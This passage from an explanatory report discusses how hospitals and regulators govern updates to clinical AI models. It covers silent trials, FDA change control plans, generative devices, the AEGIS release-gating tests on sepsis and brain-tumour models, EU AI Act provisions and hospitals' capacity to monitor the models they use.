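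But the current version's alerts bias the comparison. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and each flags 50 patients whom the other does not. In each group, 20 patients would deteriorate without an alert. Staff see only the current version's alerts, and by acting on them they prevent 10 of the 20 cases in its group. The records then show 10 correct alerts for the current version and 20 for the candidate, so the candidate looks twice as precise on these patients. A silent trial is therefore better for finding technical faults and changes in the number of alerts than for proving that the candidate is superior.

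A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the new alerts. In a staged release, a few wards use the candidate model first, and the hospital sets limits that, if crossed, stop the release from expanding to other wards. A ward can notice within days that alerts have doubled, but if it has only two sepsis cases a week, it will learn little about the model's sensitivity in a month.

The hospital can roll back a model only if it keeps the old version ready to run, along with its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, includes a change log and a way to roll back releases. Rolling back isn't always safe. If the developers updated the model because the laboratory had changed a test, the old version may make errors on the new results. Staff then need another option, such as turning off the alerts and returning to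 ordinary screening.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop and restart the model. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. It suggests testing the plan with drills. To help with later investigations, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the model's version, the relevant inputs and output, and the clinician's interpretation whenever an output materially affects care.

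### What an American manufacturer may change without asking again

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many clinical models. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's current guidance on PCCPs for AI dates from August 2025.

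Under that guidance, the plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results the model must achieve. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks. If an updated model fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

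In principle, a plan can include site-specific and automatic updates. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should say whether a change will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients, and whether software will make it automatically or people will take part. The manufacturer still has to convince the FDA that its tests are adequate. That would be hard for a model that retrains itself at each hospital, since a hospital like C might have too few cases to detect a bad update.

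Lee et al. (2026) distinguish near-real-time learning from periodic updates under controlled release, and argue that the frequency and scope of changes affect how feasible oversight is. Frozen data and silent trials suit periodic updates, but a model that updated its parameters every hour would change before a silent trial could finish.

Most authorised AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer compares its device with the version that existed before the planned changes, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A competitor therefore can't claim equivalence to an updated version unless the FDA has separately cleared that version.

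The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to a December announcement by ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates medical devices. That total doesn't show how many of these devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), or how many manufacturers have used theirs.

A PCCP also can't make up for weak evidence about the original model. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes such as death or readmission. A PCCP that requires each update to match the first version's accuracy may preserve that accuracy without anyone knowing whether the device helps patients.

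### Generative devices and models that a supplier changes

A device built on another company's language model can change even if its manufacturer does nothing. For example, a triage assistant might send each patient's notes to a supplier's model over the internet. If the supplier replaces that model, the same notes may lead to different advice, and neither the manufacturer nor the hospital will have tested the new version.

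The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. Covington explains that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever supplies the underlying model. In the paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates to that model, for example through contracts and technical controls. A contract could require advance notice and continued access to the old version. A technical control could fix the device to one version, or run a set of test cases each day and stop the device if the answers change too much.

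The paper also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA a file of information about their models, and device manufacturers could refer to that file in their own applications. This would save each manufacturer from obtaining the same details. The file wouldn't show how a supplier's update affects a particular device, so the manufacturer would still have to test that.

The FDA says its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what the agency will expect. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. Rules for generative AI devices may matter more in future than they do now because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any such device so far.

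The paper discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This might bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would move more of the risk to hospitals, some of which have little capacity to monitor a model.

### AEGIS: turning release rules into software

A PCCP needs exact rules for deciding what happens to each candidate. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, based mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, built software that applies such rules. They described it in *AEGIS*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026.

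AEGIS gives each candidate model one of four decisions: approve (release it), conditional approval (release it with extra monitoring), clinical review (send it to human experts), or reject (block it). A separate alarm warns that the model already in use may be unsafe. Having both is useful because rejecting a bad candidate doesn't solve the problem if the current model is also failing.

The main test used intensive-care records to predict sepsis. The software rejected any candidate version with a sensitivity below 65%. It called for clinical review if sensitivity was below 66%, or more than 1.5 percentage points below the first approved version's 72.3%. It gave conditional approval if the distributions of between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs had changed. The researchers created rounds 6 to 10 to trigger particular responses.

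| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Hospital A's patients | 72–75% | 93% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from A, half from hospital B | 80.9% | 88.1% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from A | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted readings | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from A | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve | No |
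| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted readings and labels | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject | Yes |

The approval in round 8 is the hardest to defend. The candidate was 2.6 points below the first approved version, outside the tolerance, and slightly less sensitive than the one AEGIS had just sent for review. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, and acknowledge that a simpler version of the rules would have required clinical review. In effect, the alarm about the old model relaxed the test for the new one, although the paper describes the alarm and the test as independent. Releasing a slightly weaker replacement may be sensible if the old model is failing, but that seems a decision for the clinical reviewers.

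Round 9 shows a different gap in the rules. AEGIS approved a candidate with 85.6% specificity, down from 93.3% in the first version, because the rules allowed specificity to fall as far as 60%. This drop more than doubled the false alarms. If about 9% of test patients had sepsis, as in the initial training data, the share of correct alerts fell from roughly 51% to 36%. Nurses who answer the alerts might have set a different minimum specificity.

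The rejected candidate in round 10 ranked patients almost as well as the first version, with an AUROC of 0.912 compared with 0.922, but it missed most sepsis cases at its alert threshold. A release test based only on AUROC could have passed it. The correlation between its ranking of inputs by SHAP value and the original ranking also fell to 0.59, after staying at about 0.90 or above in the earlier rounds. This confirmed the problem that the drop in sensitivity had already shown.

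In the sepsis test, AEGIS added every batch to the training data whether or not it accepted the new version, so rejecting this version would have left the corrupted records in the data for the next round. A hospital that rolls back a model therefore has to check what data will go into its next update.

#### Brain scans and the problem of a moving reference

The second test used a program that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers measured how much its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Each new version had to beat the last approved one on the same 200 patients, all scanned after treatment.

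AEGIS rejected the first two versions, which had trained on few scans, and approved the next five, though it raised an alarm on two of those because performance on the newest scans had dropped. The best version scored 0.742 on the 200 post-treatment patients. As the researchers added more scans taken before surgery, that score fell to 0.698, and AEGIS rejected five versions in a row. Meanwhile, scores on the new scans taken before surgery rose from 0.89 to as high as 0.93, so a hospital that mainly scans patients before surgery might have wanted one of the rejected versions.

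The researchers also tested letting a new version score slightly below the last approved one. With a tolerance of 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five of those versions. Each approval would have lowered the standard for the next, so the total drop would have reached 0.044, more than twice the tolerance. Comparing each update only with the previous version can therefore let a model get gradually worse. A fixed minimum score helps only if it is high enough, and all five versions passed the minimum of 0.676 used here.

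Afdideh and colleagues describe AEGIS as a proof of concept with illustrative limits. The sepsis model also used readings from each patient's entire intensive-care stay, so it could not have given an early warning in practice. The tests show that software can apply written rules consistently and that the rules themselves need testing.

### What European law says about planned changes

The Medical Devices Regulation is the main European Union law for clinical models that count as medical devices. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses most of these models before sale and must approve later changes that could affect their safety or performance. The AI Act adds duties and classifies most medical AI as high risk, according to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026).

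Article 43 of the AI Act covers systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not require a new assessment under the Act if the manufacturer planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This provision resembles a PCCP, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that no EU law currently provides for an equivalent plan for medical devices. A manufacturer might therefore meet this condition and still need the notified body's approval for the same update.

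Article 15 of the AI Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Retraining a sepsis model on patients whose treatment followed its own alerts could create such a feedback loop. The Act does not prescribe a solution, so developers have to choose and justify one, such as a hold-out set or a model of treatment effects.

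In 2026, amendments to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

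#### Transparency is not the same as explaining each prediction

Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that describe a system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and planned changes. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Neither article requires a SHAP chart or saliency map for every patient. A manufacturer could meet much of the transparency duty with clear test results for each patient group.

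Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation of an individual case. A person can ask for the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. This right covers only the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it could apply to emergency triage but not to an X-ray model that is high risk only because it is a medical device. The right also concerns the hospital's decision, so an account of how staff used the output could be more relevant than a map of the pixels that influenced the model.

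Under US law, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray model remains subject to FDA regulation even if it includes a saliency map.

### Who can do this work

Manufacturers can test a candidate model on patients from many hospitals, but only a hospital can see how its own staff use the model and what happens to its patients afterwards. Many hospitals don't fully evaluate their models locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals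 with higher operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have made these checks. These figures are self-reported, and a single check takes much less work than continuous monitoring.

In 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association replied that smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources, and urged the agency to address such barriers. The association is an interested party, but the number of cases needed supports part of its argument. If a sepsis model's sensitivity is about 80%, a hospital needs roughly 250 sepsis cases to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year, 7% of them with sepsis, would need about 21 months to collect that many, and the manufacturer might release another update in the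 meantime.

Monitoring without outcome labels is faster but also needs enough patients. When Afdideh and colleagues compared real patients from two hospitals, their detector reached its warning level in every batch of 500, only 11% of batches of 200 and no batches of 100. Small hospitals could pool their results, although a pooled average might hide a fault at one of them. It would be practical for the manufacturer or a shared service to handle statistical monitoring, while each hospital tracks alert numbers, reports problems and keeps the ability to turn the model off.

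National reporting systems don't fill this gap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that accountability shifts substantially to manufacturers' reports after the FDA authorises a device. The agency's database collects adverse events, and a slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. Hospitals may not recognise individual errors either. In a survey of 124 people, mostly in quality, safety, risk or compliance roles, 31% said they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and another 35% were unsure whether they had (ECRI, August 2026).

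On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from American hospitals, publish the results on a public dashboard and test selected devices in its laboratory. A small hospital could then learn that a device has started to fail elsewhere. But ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and those that volunteer may be better at monitoring than those that most need help. To detect harmful updates, the system will also need to record which version of a device each hospital was using and when that version changed.
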